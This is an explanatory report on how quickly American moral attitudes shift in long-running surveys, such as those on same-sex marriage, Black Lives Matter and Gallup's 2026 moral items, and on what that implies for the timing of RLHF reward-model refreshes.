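# How Fast Public Moral Attitudes Change and How Often Reward Models Are Updated

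## Reward models, repeated surveys and the question of timing

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text by estimating how much people would prefer it to the alternatives. Companies that build AI chatbots train them to give answers that score higher, as part of a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns to score text from the recorded choices of people who compared pairs of answers. Some of those choices involve a moral opinion, for instance when the answers deal with abortion or divorce.

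Polling organisations have asked the public the same moral questions for decades, so anyone can look up how fast moral opinion changes. A reward model is trained on choices people made in particular weeks, and those choices don't change until the developer collects new ones.

### From choices to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect people's choices between answers and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

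The choices come largely from paid workers, called annotators. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks which is better; each recorded choice is a preference label. Some companies offer an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but developers still reduce the mark to a simple choice of one answer over the other before training, as Lambert notes in the chapter *Preference Data*. Annotators follow detailed written instructions that the developer and the data vendor agree on beforehand. A typical contract might run for six weeks, with a batch of labels arriving each week.

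To turn choices into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength. The chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score and can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes:

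P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability the same because the difference doesn't change.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to attend her brother's wedding to another man, which some of her relatives call a sin. Answer A treats it as a family wedding like any other and helps her handle the relatives. Answer B first weighs whether such a marriage is right. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives a 69% chance that an annotator picks A. Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the annotator's choice. If the annotator picks A, the loss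 is 0.37. If the annotator picks B, it is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

With many labels on this pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed split. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41, and an even split gives a gap of zero. Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels on one pair, so the model has to generalise across many prompts, and it does so roughly. In work published up to 2023, reward models agreed with human judges about 60% to 75% of the time.

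### Why a reward model has a date

The formula has no term for time. The reward model trains on a fixed set of labels, and the gap of 0.85 does not change after training ends. If the public later moves from 70–30 to an even split on answers of this kind, the reward model still scores A higher by 0.85, and any chatbot that a developer trains with it inherits that margin.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, pointed out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards, such as the energy a machine uses, whereas human preferences "constantly drift". They listed the belief that this drift is harmless among the field's presumptions, which practitioners accept without theoretical support. They also observed that a company may keep a private reward model and reuse it to train its next chatbot,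 so labels bought for one product can affect a later one.

It is less clear whose opinions the labels record. Lambert and his co-authors asked whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and left the question open. To the extent that annotators follow instructions, the labels record the views of whoever wrote the instructions, at the time of writing. Developers also build the reward model on a language model that has already absorbed opinions from text of many periods. Many teams new to RLHF use another AI model instead of human annotators to make the comparisons, and the opinions in those labels are as old as that model's training.

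### Three long-running surveys

Most of the evidence on how fast moral opinion changes comes from three survey programmes, which all depend on asking the same question repeatedly.

Gallup, an American polling company, runs a telephone poll on values and beliefs every May. Interviewers read out a list of issues and ask respondents whether, regardless of whether each should be legal, they "personally believe that in general it is morally acceptable or morally wrong". Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) gives results from 1,001 adults across the United States, though only about 750 of them heard any one item on the moral list. Gallup has asked the question every year since 2001 and now tracks 20 behaviours, from divorce to the cloning of humans, according to its *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The wording of the item on same-sex relations has changed over that period, from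 "homosexual behavior" (until 2004) to "homosexual relations" (2006 to 2008) and then to "gay or lesbian relations".

The General Social Survey (GSS) is older and less frequent. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, began it in 1972, ran it almost every year until 1994 and has since run it roughly every two years. Early rounds had about 1,500 respondents, and rounds since 1994 have had between around 2,000 and 4,500. An interview lasts about 90 minutes. Its questions on sexual morality offer four answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", where Gallup offers two. Since 1988 NORC has put many of the regular questions to a random two-thirds of the sample, so that the survey can include more of them.

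The GSS was a face-to-face survey for most of its history, but the pandemic pushed the 2021 round mostly onto the web, and the 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed web and personal interviews. This complicates comparisons between years, because people may answer differently online than in person. NORC tested part of the problem in 2022 by varying which method it offered first, and its *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports equivalent estimates either way. Results also arrive late. According to Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology Professor to Add Questions to 2026 General Social Survey* (2026), fieldwork for the 2026 round was due to run from April through November. NORC archives its data about six months after collection ends, so the newest GSS data available in December 2026 are from 2024.

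The World Values Survey has interviewed people in waves since 1981 in more than 120 countries, which hold almost 90% of the world's population according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. Waves are nominally five years apart, but a single wave can take that long, as the seventh did from 2017 to 2022. National samples usually range from just over 1,000 people to a few thousand. Interviewers show respondents a card and ask whether a given act can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

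Anyone reporting results from a ten-point scale must decide which answers count as disapproval. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts answers from 1 to 4. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of survey data, shows that 17% of the 2,596 respondents to the 2017 United States survey chose 1, and about 25% chose 1 to 4. Both figures are correct, but comparing them as if they measured the same thing would suggest an eight-point change in opinion that did not happen.

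### What can lie behind a change between two readings

Some of the difference between any two survey results is due to chance, because each survey reaches only a sample of the population, and another sample drawn on the same day would have given a slightly different answer. The gap between a sample's answer and the whole population's is called sampling error. For a share near 50%, a simple random sample of n people gives a result within 0.98/√n of the true figure 95 times in 100, which is 3.1 percentage points for 1,001 people. Gallup states a margin of 4 points because it weights its respondents to match the population, which makes a sample less precise. For a moral item put to 750 people, the stated margin is 5 points.

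The difference between two years' survey results has a larger margin of error than either result, because both contain error. The margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two results of ±5 points give a difference with a margin of about ±7. On an evenly divided question, a five-point change from one May to the next could therefore be chance alone. The margin is somewhat smaller for lopsided questions.

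When a change in survey results is too large to be chance, the survey's design limits what we can learn about whose views changed. Gallup's poll, the World Values Survey and the main GSS are repeated cross-sections, which draw a new sample each time and so measure only the net shift. If a tenth of the public turns against gambling in the same year that another tenth comes to accept it, the survey shows no change. A panel, which interviews the same people again, would detect both shifts. NORC ran panels alongside the GSS from 2006, interviewing people three times over four years, and in 2008 it reinterviewed 1,536 of its 2006 respondents. But people drop out of panels, and nobody who comes of age after the first interview is added.

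Public opinion can change even if no individual changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. This is called cohort replacement, as distinct from within-person change, in which individuals come to think differently. Gallup's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast replacement can shift opinion. In May 2026, 81% of Americans aged 18 to 34 called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over. Suppose that 1.5% of adults die each year, holding the older group's views, and are replaced by new adults who hold the younger group's views. Acceptance in the whole population then rises by 1.5% of the 33-point gap, or about half a point a year. The age gap in Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2025) was only 19 points, which would give about 0.3 points a year, but the samples for each age group are small,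 so their figures fluctuate.

This estimate is crude, since people's views may also shift as they age, whatever their generation. It is still useful for judging how fast generational replacement alone can change opinion. If opinion on such an issue moves by two or three points a year for several years, most of the movement has to come from people changing their minds. A real fall in acceptance would also require people to change their minds, because on these figures replacement only raises acceptance. Changes of mind can happen faster than replacement and reverse more easily.

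### Opinions about conduct and choices between answers

Pollsters ask people what they think of conduct, while annotators decide which of two texts is the better answer. These are different measurements, but a large shift in one would probably show up to some extent in the other.

In the wedding example, someone who would tell Gallup that gay relations are morally wrong might still choose answer A because B doesn't answer the woman's question. Someone who finds them acceptable might choose B because it takes the relatives seriously. Lambert stresses that the winning answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be poor. If both answers take the same moral position, the label contains no information about that position. The samples also differ. Gallup dials random telephone numbers and weights the results to match the census, while annotators are whoever the vendor has hired.

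A five-point change in a poll does not mean that labels would also change by five points. A developer can use a poll to infer that old labels on a subject may be out of date, and in which direction, but not to estimate the size of the resulting error in the reward model's scores.

### The question of timing

A refresh occurs when a developer collects new preference labels and retrains the reward model on them, and the refresh interval is the time between two consecutive refreshes. Outsiders know little about these intervals, and Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. Whatever the interval, the question is what each refresh captures if opinion changes at one speed and developers renew labels at another.

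If an opinion drifts by half a point a year and the reward model is refreshed every two years, the labels are never more than about one point behind the public. None of the three surveys could detect a change that small between one reading and the next, so the refresh hardly matters for that opinion. If an opinion instead jumps eight points after some event and falls back within the year, a refresh at the peak builds the jump into the reward model for two years. For most of that time, the older labels would have been closer to public opinion. More frequent refreshes would correct the mistake sooner, but they would also catch more of these swings.

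When a developer refreshes a reward model, it may also hire different annotators and rewrite their instructions. The new labels usually compare answers from the newest version of the chatbot, because training works best on a model's own recent output. A difference between old and new labels may therefore come from a lasting change in opinion, a short-lived swing, or a switch to a vendor in another country. Telling these apart requires asking the same question in the same way at least once more, some time later.

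## Same-sex relations and marriage in United States polls, 1996 to 2026

American opinion has changed more on same-sex relationships than on almost anything else pollsters ask about. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults who said the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid rose from 27% in March 1996 to 71% in May 2022, a rise of 44 points, or 1.7 points a year. The share who said gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001, when Gallup first asked, to 71% in 2022, a rise of 31 points, or 1.5 points a year. Both shares have fallen since.

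### An uneven rise

Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose by an average of 1.7 points a year, but the pace was uneven. Support rose 13 points in the first 13 years of the series, reaching 40% in 2009, and 31 points in the next 13. It also fell at times, from 46% in 2007 to 40% in 2008 and from 67% in 2018 to 63% in 2019. Anyone comparing only the two readings in either pair could have concluded that the rise was over.

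Part of the variation between polls comes from question order. Gallup usually asks about same-sex marriage after other questions about gay rights and relations, and when it did so in May 2004, 42% were in favour. In March and July of that year, it left out the earlier questions and found 33% and 32% in favour. Support is unlikely to have risen nine points and then fallen ten within four months. At the long-run rate, a ten-point change takes about six years. Rewriting annotators' instructions between refreshes could shift preference labels in the same way.

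The GSS asks a different question of a different sample, with similar results. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) reports that approval of marriage rights for same-sex couples rose from 11.8% in 1988 to 67.5% in 2022, a trend of 1.67 points a year. The average across 504 GSS attitude questions was 0.34 points a year.

Rosenfeld wrote the addendum because the GSS mistakenly left out the word "should" from 2006 to 2018, asking whether people agreed that homosexual couples "have the right to marry". After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, that was partly a question of fact. Approval was 67.6% in 2018 and 64.4% in 2021, when the word was restored. The GSS also switched to web interviews in 2021, so the wording, the method or both may partly explain the three-point drop.

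The GSS has included a question about the morality of same-sex relations since 1973, and the answers shifted abruptly towards acceptance in the early 1990s. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) found that 77.4% of Americans called such relations "always wrong" in 1991 and 66.1% in 1993. He suggested that Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in the 1992 presidential campaign contributed to the drop. The share never returned to its 1991 level, although an observer in 1993 would have had good reason to suspect a short-lived swing, since few opinions move 11 points in two years.

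### How much of the rise came from people changing their minds

Cohort replacement, at roughly half a point a year, can explain only part of a rise this fast. That estimate assumed that 1.5% of adults are replaced each year. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) reports that Millennials, defined as people born since 1980, grew from 9% of adults in 2003 to 27% in 2013. Everyone who turned 18 in that decade was a Millennial, so newcomers made up about 1.8% of adults each year. Multiplying an intermediate rate of 1.6% by the 33-point age gap of 2026 gives 0.53 points a year.

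At that pace, replacement would have taken nearly 60 years to produce the 31 points that acceptance gained in 21 years. It accounts for about 11 of those points, and people changing their minds account for the other 20 or so. The estimate for replacement may be too high, because a 33-point gap is unusually wide. Gallup (2024) reported a 15-point gap, which would yield only a quarter of a point a year.

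A more careful calculation gives a result close to the rough one. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, fitted a regression to the individual answers of almost 40,000 GSS respondents. It predicts whether someone answers "not wrong at all" from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth. For 2002 to 2018, each later year of birth added 0.56 points. The average respondent's birth year moved forward by about 14.6 years over the period, so cohort replacement contributed 8.2 points, or half a point a year. Among people born in the same year, each later survey year added 1.31 points, or 21 points over the 16 years.

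| Period | Total change (points) | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The two parts don't add up exactly to the total, because the method fits straight lines to an uneven series. The method also can't fully separate the effect of growing older from the effect of the period people are living through.

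Cohort replacement contributed between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year throughout. Change within cohorts rose from −0.3 points a year in the first period to +1.3 in the last, which accounts for most of the acceleration. National figures changed little in the first period because young adults were more accepting than the people they replaced, while Americans who were already adults became less accepting.

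People's own accounts of their opinions roughly fit this picture. In 2013, Pew asked supporters of same-sex marriage whether they had always held that view, and 28% of them, or 14% of all adults, said they had changed their minds. Opponents made up 44% of adults, and 41% of adults said they had always been opposed. Even if the remaining 3% had all switched from support to opposition, the net movement toward support would be 11 points, compared with a total rise in support of 16 points since 2003. The comparison is inexact because people's memories of their earlier opinions are unreliable and some of the changes may date from before 2003. About a third of those who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay.

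The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* found that support for same-sex marriage rose by about 30 points within each generation after 2004, including from 20% to 49% among people born between 1928 and 1945. The article treated this as an exception to the pattern in its title. Lee and Mutz (2018) followed the same people from 2008 to 2016 in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* and also judged the change too fast to be explained by generational replacement alone.

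### The fall since 2022

Moral acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 71% to 64% in the year to May 2023, stayed there for two more years and slipped to 62% in 2026. Support for same-sex marriage began to fall later, holding at 71% in 2023 before dropping to 69%, 68% and then 65%. None of these drops in support for marriage exceeds the margin of error for a difference between two such polls, which is nearly six points, and the 2023 drop in moral acceptance only just reaches its margin of seven points. The decline is believable because later polls did not show a recovery.

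Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) attributes most of the decline in support for legal same-sex marriage to Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026. Democratic support was 87% in both 2022 and 2026, while support among independents fell six points to 67%. The share of Republicans who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable also fell, mostly within a year. It went from 56% in May 2022 to 41% in May 2023, according to Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. Say Same-Sex Relations Morally Acceptable* (2023), and was 35% by 2026.

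The national figure is an average of the figures for Republicans, Democrats and independents, weighted by each group's size. If half of adults are independents and a quarter belong to each party, which roughly reproduces Gallup's totals, an 18-point fall among Republicans lowers the national figure by only 4.5 points. Any gain among the other groups offsets some of that fall.

Between 2022 and 2025, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell 14 points, to 41%, while support rose by one point among Democrats and about three among independents. National support went from 71% to 68%, a change well within the margin of error. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) described national support as steady but also reported a 47-point gap between the parties, the widest since the series began. Support among independents then dropped nine points in a single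 year, but this is one poll result for one subgroup, and the May 2027 poll could easily reverse it.

A reward model averages over its annotators in the same way, except that each group's weight depends on whom the vendor hired. Suppose, unrealistically, that annotators' choices split exactly as the poll answers did. With a pool of Republicans, the best-fitting gap in reward between the accepting answer and the disapproving one would go from ln(55/45), or +0.20, in 2022 to ln(37/63), or −0.53, in 2026, so the disapproving answer would now score higher. With a pool that matched the whole country, the gap would shrink from about 0.90 to 0.62, and the accepting answer would still score higher. With a pool of Democrats, the gap would not change.

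PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, reports a national trend much like Gallup's but a different one among Republicans. It interviewed more than 22,000 adults during 2025. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) shows that national support for same-sex marriage rose from 53% in 2015 to 69% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2025. Republican support was 49% in 2025 and has hardly changed. The Stream's *Survey Shows Support for Same-Sex Marriage Declining* gives PRRI's Republican figures as 49% in 2022 and 47% in 2023, and PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* gives 50% for 2024.

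Chance is not a plausible explanation for PRRI's flat line, since its 2025 sample included nearly 7,000 Republicans. It is not a plausible explanation for Gallup's 18-point fall either, even though a typical Gallup poll reaches only a few hundred Republicans. The two organisations may be measuring different groups. PRRI counts 31% of adults as Republicans and only 26% as independents, with another 15% in other parties or unsure, so Gallup's Republicans may be a smaller and more committed group. The questions also differ. PRRI asks about "allowing same-sex couples to marry legally", while Gallup asks about marriages being valid with the same rights as traditional ones. It isn't obvious that either difference could explain why one trend is flat and the other falls steeply. Both pollsters' results support a national fall of four to six points.

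The percentage of Republicans who support same-sex marriage could also have fallen after 2022 because some supporters stopped calling themselves Republicans, without anyone changing their mind about marriage. Gallup draws a new sample each year, so its figures can't rule this out.

The cause is not well established either. Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at Gallup, said in Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) that the 2024 election campaign "could have been part of this". But the largest Republican drop on the moral question had already happened by May 2023. Gallup's article points to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. This explanation fits the dates better, but the article gives no other evidence for it.

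Generational replacement still raised acceptance by perhaps two points over the four years. Since acceptance fell by nine points overall, people changing their minds must have lowered it by about 11, or somewhat less if the 2022 reading was too high by chance. The effect of replacement may be weakening. In PRRI's data, support for same-sex marriage among adults under 30 slipped from 71% in 2015 to 67% in 2025, while support among those aged 65 and over rose from 41% to 61%. With the remaining six-point gap, replacement would raise support by a tenth of a point a year. Gallup's 2026 figures still show a wide gap on marriage, with 78% of the youngest group in favour and 52% of the oldest.

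### Predictions from 2015 and from 2022

Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in May 2015, shortly before the *Obergefell* ruling, an average of 1.74 points a year. Extending that line gives 72% for 2022, one point above what Gallup found, so the projection would have looked accurate for seven years. The same line gives 79% for 2026.

| Question | Observer's year | Reading that year | Trend extended to 2026 | Actual reading in 2026 |
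|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 2015 | 60% | 79% | 65% |
| Marriage | 2022 | 71% | 78% | 65% |
| Moral acceptance | 2015 | 63% | 81% | 62% |
| Moral acceptance | 2022 | 71% | 77% | 62% |

All of these observers would have predicted the 2026 results more accurately by assuming no change. From 2015 to 2022, though, extending the trend was far more accurate than assuming no change, which would have missed by 11 points on marriage.

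Estimates of how fast support is changing depend heavily on the years used. AP-NORC's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights*, which drew on the 2014 GSS, reported that support rose from 48% to 56% in two years, and from 31% to 45% among Republicans. At seven points a year, Republican support would have passed 100% by 2022. Using a longer period could make change look too slow. Gallup's figures rose one point a year from 1996 to 2009, a pace that would have put support at 53% in 2022. Rosenfeld recalls that by 2008, supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state referendums, and many scholars thought legalisation so remote that pressing for it might do harm.

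After Gallup's figure fell from 71% to 64%, Downey (2023), in *Backlash of Homophobia?*, offered to bet that the next reading would be at least three points higher. The case for this was reasonable. The 2022 figure had been a record, so some of the fall was a return to the trend line, about one point by Downey's estimate. Another four or five points lay within the usual year-to-year scatter. Generational replacement could not lower support unless young people turned against same-sex relations, and Downey thought it unlikely that changes of mind would reverse, because people's moral concern tends to widen over time. The next two readings were both 64%.

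Downey was right about the direction of generational replacement, but it adds only about half a point a year to acceptance. Changes of mind had added more than twice as much, but on Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures they had worked against acceptance between 1973 and 1991. Gallup's moral series begins in 2001, so nobody could have learned about that earlier reversal from Gallup's data alone.

If one reward model's labels had exactly matched responses to Gallup's moral question in May 2015, and another's had been updated to match them in May 2022, with no later updates to either, the older model would have been eight points off in May 2022. A year later, the older model would have been one point off and the newer one seven, and the older model would have been closer at every reading since.

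## Two sudden changes: Black Lives Matter in 2020 and Gallup's moral survey in 2026

Moral acceptance of same-sex relations took two decades to rise 31 points in Gallup's polls. Support for the Black Lives Matter movement rose about a third as much within a few weeks in 2020 and then fell back. Several pollsters kept asking about the movement, so there is a record of how support changed afterward. Gallup's May 2026 moral survey also showed sudden drops of six to nine points on five questions, but Gallup has not yet asked those questions again.

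### The rise and fall of support for Black Lives Matter

Black Lives Matter is a movement against racism and police violence towards Black Americans. It became prominent in 2013, after a jury acquitted George Zimmerman of murdering Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. On 25 May 2020, Derek Chauvin, a white police officer in Minneapolis, killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, by kneeling on his neck. A video of the killing came out the next day, and by 27 May protests had spread across the country.

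Pew Research Center found that 67% of American adults supported Black Lives Matter between 4 and 10 June 2020. By 8 to 13 September, support had fallen to 55%, and strong support had fallen from 38% to 29%, according to KVIA's *Public support for the Black Lives Matter movement has dropped since June*. A year later, support was again 55% in a survey of 10,371 adults, according to *Support for Black Lives Matter declined after George Floyd protests* (Horowitz, 2021). It was 56% in March 2022 and 51% in 2023, the lowest Pew had recorded, according to The Washington Times (2023). The latest figure is 52%, from *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter* (Horowitz, Cox and Hurst, 2025).

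Strong support for Black Lives Matter fell from 29% in September 2020 to 26% in 2022, while total support held steady. In 2023 total support also fell, and strong support dropped to 22%, according to Pew Research Center's *Views on the Black Lives Matter movement* (2023).

Measuring how much of the rise lasted requires a starting level, and Pew had no reading from the spring of 2020. Its last one before the protests was 55%, from a telephone survey in August 2017. Pew later moved its polling online, and Horowitz warned that the telephone figure may not be comparable. If it is comparable, the whole 12-point rise had disappeared within about three months, and by 2023 support was four points below its 2017 level.

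The online polling company Civiqs has tracked opinion of Black Lives Matter daily since April 2017. Partisan websites published most of its figures. The fullest set for 2020 appears in *Rampant Rioting Comes Back To Haunt BLM as Poll Reveals Tumbling Support*, a commentary in The Western Journal, a conservative site. Support was 42% for most of April, 46% on the day of Floyd's death, 53% on 3 June and 49% around the start of September. In autumn 2021 UnHerd reported 43% in support and 44% opposed.

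These figures are approximate. Daily Kos' *Civiqs Daily Tracking Poll Shows Dramatic Increase in Support* (2020), a release on a liberal site, put support at 49% on 2 June, four points below the figure later published for 3 June. The Christian Science Monitor's *How support for Black Lives Matter has surged, in one chart* put opposition at the peak at 25%, while The Western Journal put it at 28%. A tracker that smooths its daily samples may revise its figures for recent days as new interviews arrive, which could explain both differences.

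| Measure | Before the protests | June 2020 | September 2020 | Autumn 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, support | 55% (2017) | 67% | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| Civiqs, support | 42% (April 2020) | 53% | 49% | 43% | – |
| Civiqs, opposition | 31% (April 2020) | 28% | 37% | 44% | – |
| Civiqs, support among people who took a side | 58% | 65% | 57% | 49% | – |

By September 2020, the rise in support had disappeared in Pew's polls, while Civiqs still showed 7 points of its 11-point rise. The difference comes mostly from people without an opinion. Civiqs lets respondents say that they neither support nor oppose the movement, and the share who did so fell from 25% in April to 12% in September. Nearly all of Pew's respondents choose a side. If we exclude these respondents without an opinion from the Civiqs figures, as the last row of the table does, support was back to its April level by September,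 which matches Pew.

### A rough half-life

The simplest model of a fading swing assumes that the same fraction disappears in each period. If the rise was J points at its peak and R points remain after time t, the half-life h is:

h = t × ln 2 / ln(J/R)

For the raw Civiqs support figure, J is 11 and R is 7 after 13 weeks, so h is about 20 weeks. The autumn 2021 figure, with one point left after 16 or 17 months, gives an h of about 21 weeks. It is somewhat reassuring that the two estimates nearly agree, but two data points can't establish the shape of a curve.

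The increase in the margin of support over opposition faded much faster. The margin went from 11 points in April to 25 on 3 June and back to 12 in September, which implies a half-life of three and a half weeks. If the true September margin was two points higher, the half-life would be six weeks. Pew's series gives a similar result. Measured from a starting level of 55%, the increase in support was gone by September. Even if sampling error hid a remaining increase of a point and a half, the half-life was at most about a month.

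Pew's series looks more like a fast fade that ended within three months, followed by a separate decline between 2022 and 2023, which Pew traced mostly to white adults, than a single fade to the 2023 level of 51%. If the true starting level had been near 51%, the rise would have been 16 points, with a quarter of it remaining after three months and a half-life of seven weeks. At that rate, support should have reached 51% well before September 2021, but it was still 55% then and 56% the following March.

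The balance of opinion had a half-life of roughly three to seven weeks, while support as a share of all respondents, including the undecided, had a half-life of about five months. The shorter figure is the better guide to preference labels because developers reduce each annotator's rating to a choice between two answers, even if that annotator would tell Civiqs "neither".

Other polls show a similarly fast fall. The Western Journal cites a Politico/Morning Consult poll in which favourable views of the movement dropped from 61% in June to 52% at the end of August. It also cites Marquette Law School polls in Wisconsin, where they dropped from 59% in mid-June to 49% in early August. Each Marquette poll reached about 800 voters, so a five-point difference would have been statistically significant. AP-NORC's *Growing disapproval of protests against police* (2020) reports that the shifts in opinion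 on race relations had receded by September.

The cause of the fall is disputed. The Western Journal blames rioting, and others blame Donald Trump's attacks on the movement. The unrest in Kenosha in late August, another popular explanation, cannot have caused the ten-point drop in the Wisconsin polls, because the drop came first. In an essay for The New York Times, the political scientists Jennifer Chudy and Hakeem Jefferson argued that part of the surge was only shock at one filmed killing. Pew's other questions give this some support, since views on the state of racial equality in general changed only slightly between 2019 and 2020, according to Horowitz and colleagues.

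### Whose opinions moved, and for how long

The best evidence on individual groups comes from Reny and Newman (2021), *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*. They used an online survey that had interviewed about 900 people a day since July 2019, 378,507 in all. By 28 May 2020 the protests had spread nationwide. Reny and Newman fitted one line to the answers before that date and another to the answers after it, then measured the gap between the lines there. The design works because nobody could have anticipated the killing, so people interviewed just before and just after should otherwise be alike.

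Unfavourable opinion of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The perception that Black Americans face discrimination rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Reny and Newman found that opinions about subjects unrelated to the event, such as Evangelicals or Barack Obama, barely moved. They also found little or no change after 15 other police killings of unarmed Black people that had not set off national protests. The size of the shift varied with whether people followed politics and the news, but not with whether they lived near a protest.

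White respondents drifted back towards their earlier views over the following weeks, while the shifts among Black, Latino and Asian respondents lasted longer. Almost all of the change in views of the police came from people low in racial prejudice and from strong Democrats. Their shift also shrank considerably, but several months later they still viewed the police less favourably than before Floyd's death. The data end in September 2020, so they can't show whether this difference lasted. Each week's survey also sampled different people, so some of the apparent change within a group could come from people joining or leaving it, though Reny and Newman found no meaningful change in partisanship.

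Support for the movement itself followed a different pattern, rising and then falling among Republicans. Daily Kos' *As Trump cowers in bunker public support for Black Lives Matters surges* reports that Republicans' net support rose 17 points between 13 March and 2 June 2020, against 13 points for everyone. Chudy and Jefferson found that by 2021 white Americans and Republicans supported the movement less than they had before Floyd's death, while nonwhite groups kept a higher level of net support.

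Measures of racial bias also rebounded. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Examines the Effect of 2020 BLM Protests* reports that white Americans' bias fell rapidly after the protests began, then slowly rose to nearly its old level by the end of the year. The study it summarises, *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*, tested whether changing social norms had caused the drop and found no evidence that they had.

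Earlier cases could have warned an observer in June 2020 that the change might not last. *Attitudes about police and race in the United States 2020–2021* recounts that support for the Los Angeles police collapsed after officers beat Rodney King in 1991 and recovered over the next few years. National confidence in the police hit its lowest level since 1993 after the Ferguson protests of 2014 and was back to its historical average by 2017. But some fast changes last. Disapproval of same-sex relations fell 11 points in two years in the early 1990s and never returned to its earlier level.

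If annotators in June 2020 had split between a sympathetic answer about the movement and a critical one exactly as Pew's respondents did, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' reward scores would have been ln(67/33), or 0.71, compared with 0.20 in September. A reward model updated that June would have been off by 11 to 16 percentage points at every later reading, while one built on the 2017 figure would have been off by at most four.

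### Gallup's twenty behaviours in May 2026

Gallup ran its annual survey on the moral acceptability of 20 behaviours from 1 to 17 May 2026. It reported that acceptance of five had fallen significantly in a year and that acceptance of six was at a record low. Three behaviours were in both groups.

| Behaviour | Morally acceptable | Significant fall since 2025 | Record low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using birth control | 83% | Yes | Yes |
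| Divorce | 74% | | |
| Sex between unmarried people | 65% | | |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 62% | | |
| Research on embryonic stem cells | 59% | | |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 58% | Yes | |
| Gambling | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Buying clothing made of animal fur | 57% | | |
| The death penalty | 52% | | Yes |
| Abortion | 49% | | |
| Medical testing on animals | About half | | Yes |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | About half | | |
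| Sex between teenagers | 35% | Yes | |
| Cloning animals | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| Changing one's gender | Minority | | Yes |
| Pornography, polygamy, suicide, cloning humans, extramarital affairs | Minority | | |

The five declines have no obvious subject in common. Birth control, unmarried parenthood and teenage sex are related, but gambling and animal cloning are separate subjects. No single event in the preceding year was relevant to all five in the way that Floyd's killing was relevant to views of the police.

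### Testing the drops against chance

Gallup's stated margin of error for a whole sample is 4 points, so two polls must differ by 5.7 points to rule out chance, and a drop of six points is enough. Gallup asks each moral item of a smaller sample, with a 5-point margin, which raises the threshold to 7.1 points on an evenly divided question. A six-point drop on gambling would fall short of that threshold, and a nine-point drop would exceed it. On birth control, a drop of about five points would be enough, because opinion is so lopsided that samples vary less.

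A second difficulty is the number of questions. Gallup asks about 20 behaviours, and the usual significance test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. So in a year with no change in opinion, about one behaviour should appear to have moved significantly, up or down. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and the chance of five or more false drops is about 1 in 9,000.

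The results on these questions are not independent, because the same people answer all of them. If a poll happens to reach too many regular churchgoers, it will understate acceptance of birth control, unmarried parenthood and teenage sex at the same time. Gallup weights its sample to match the census, but the census doesn't ask about religion, so weighting can't fully correct the error.

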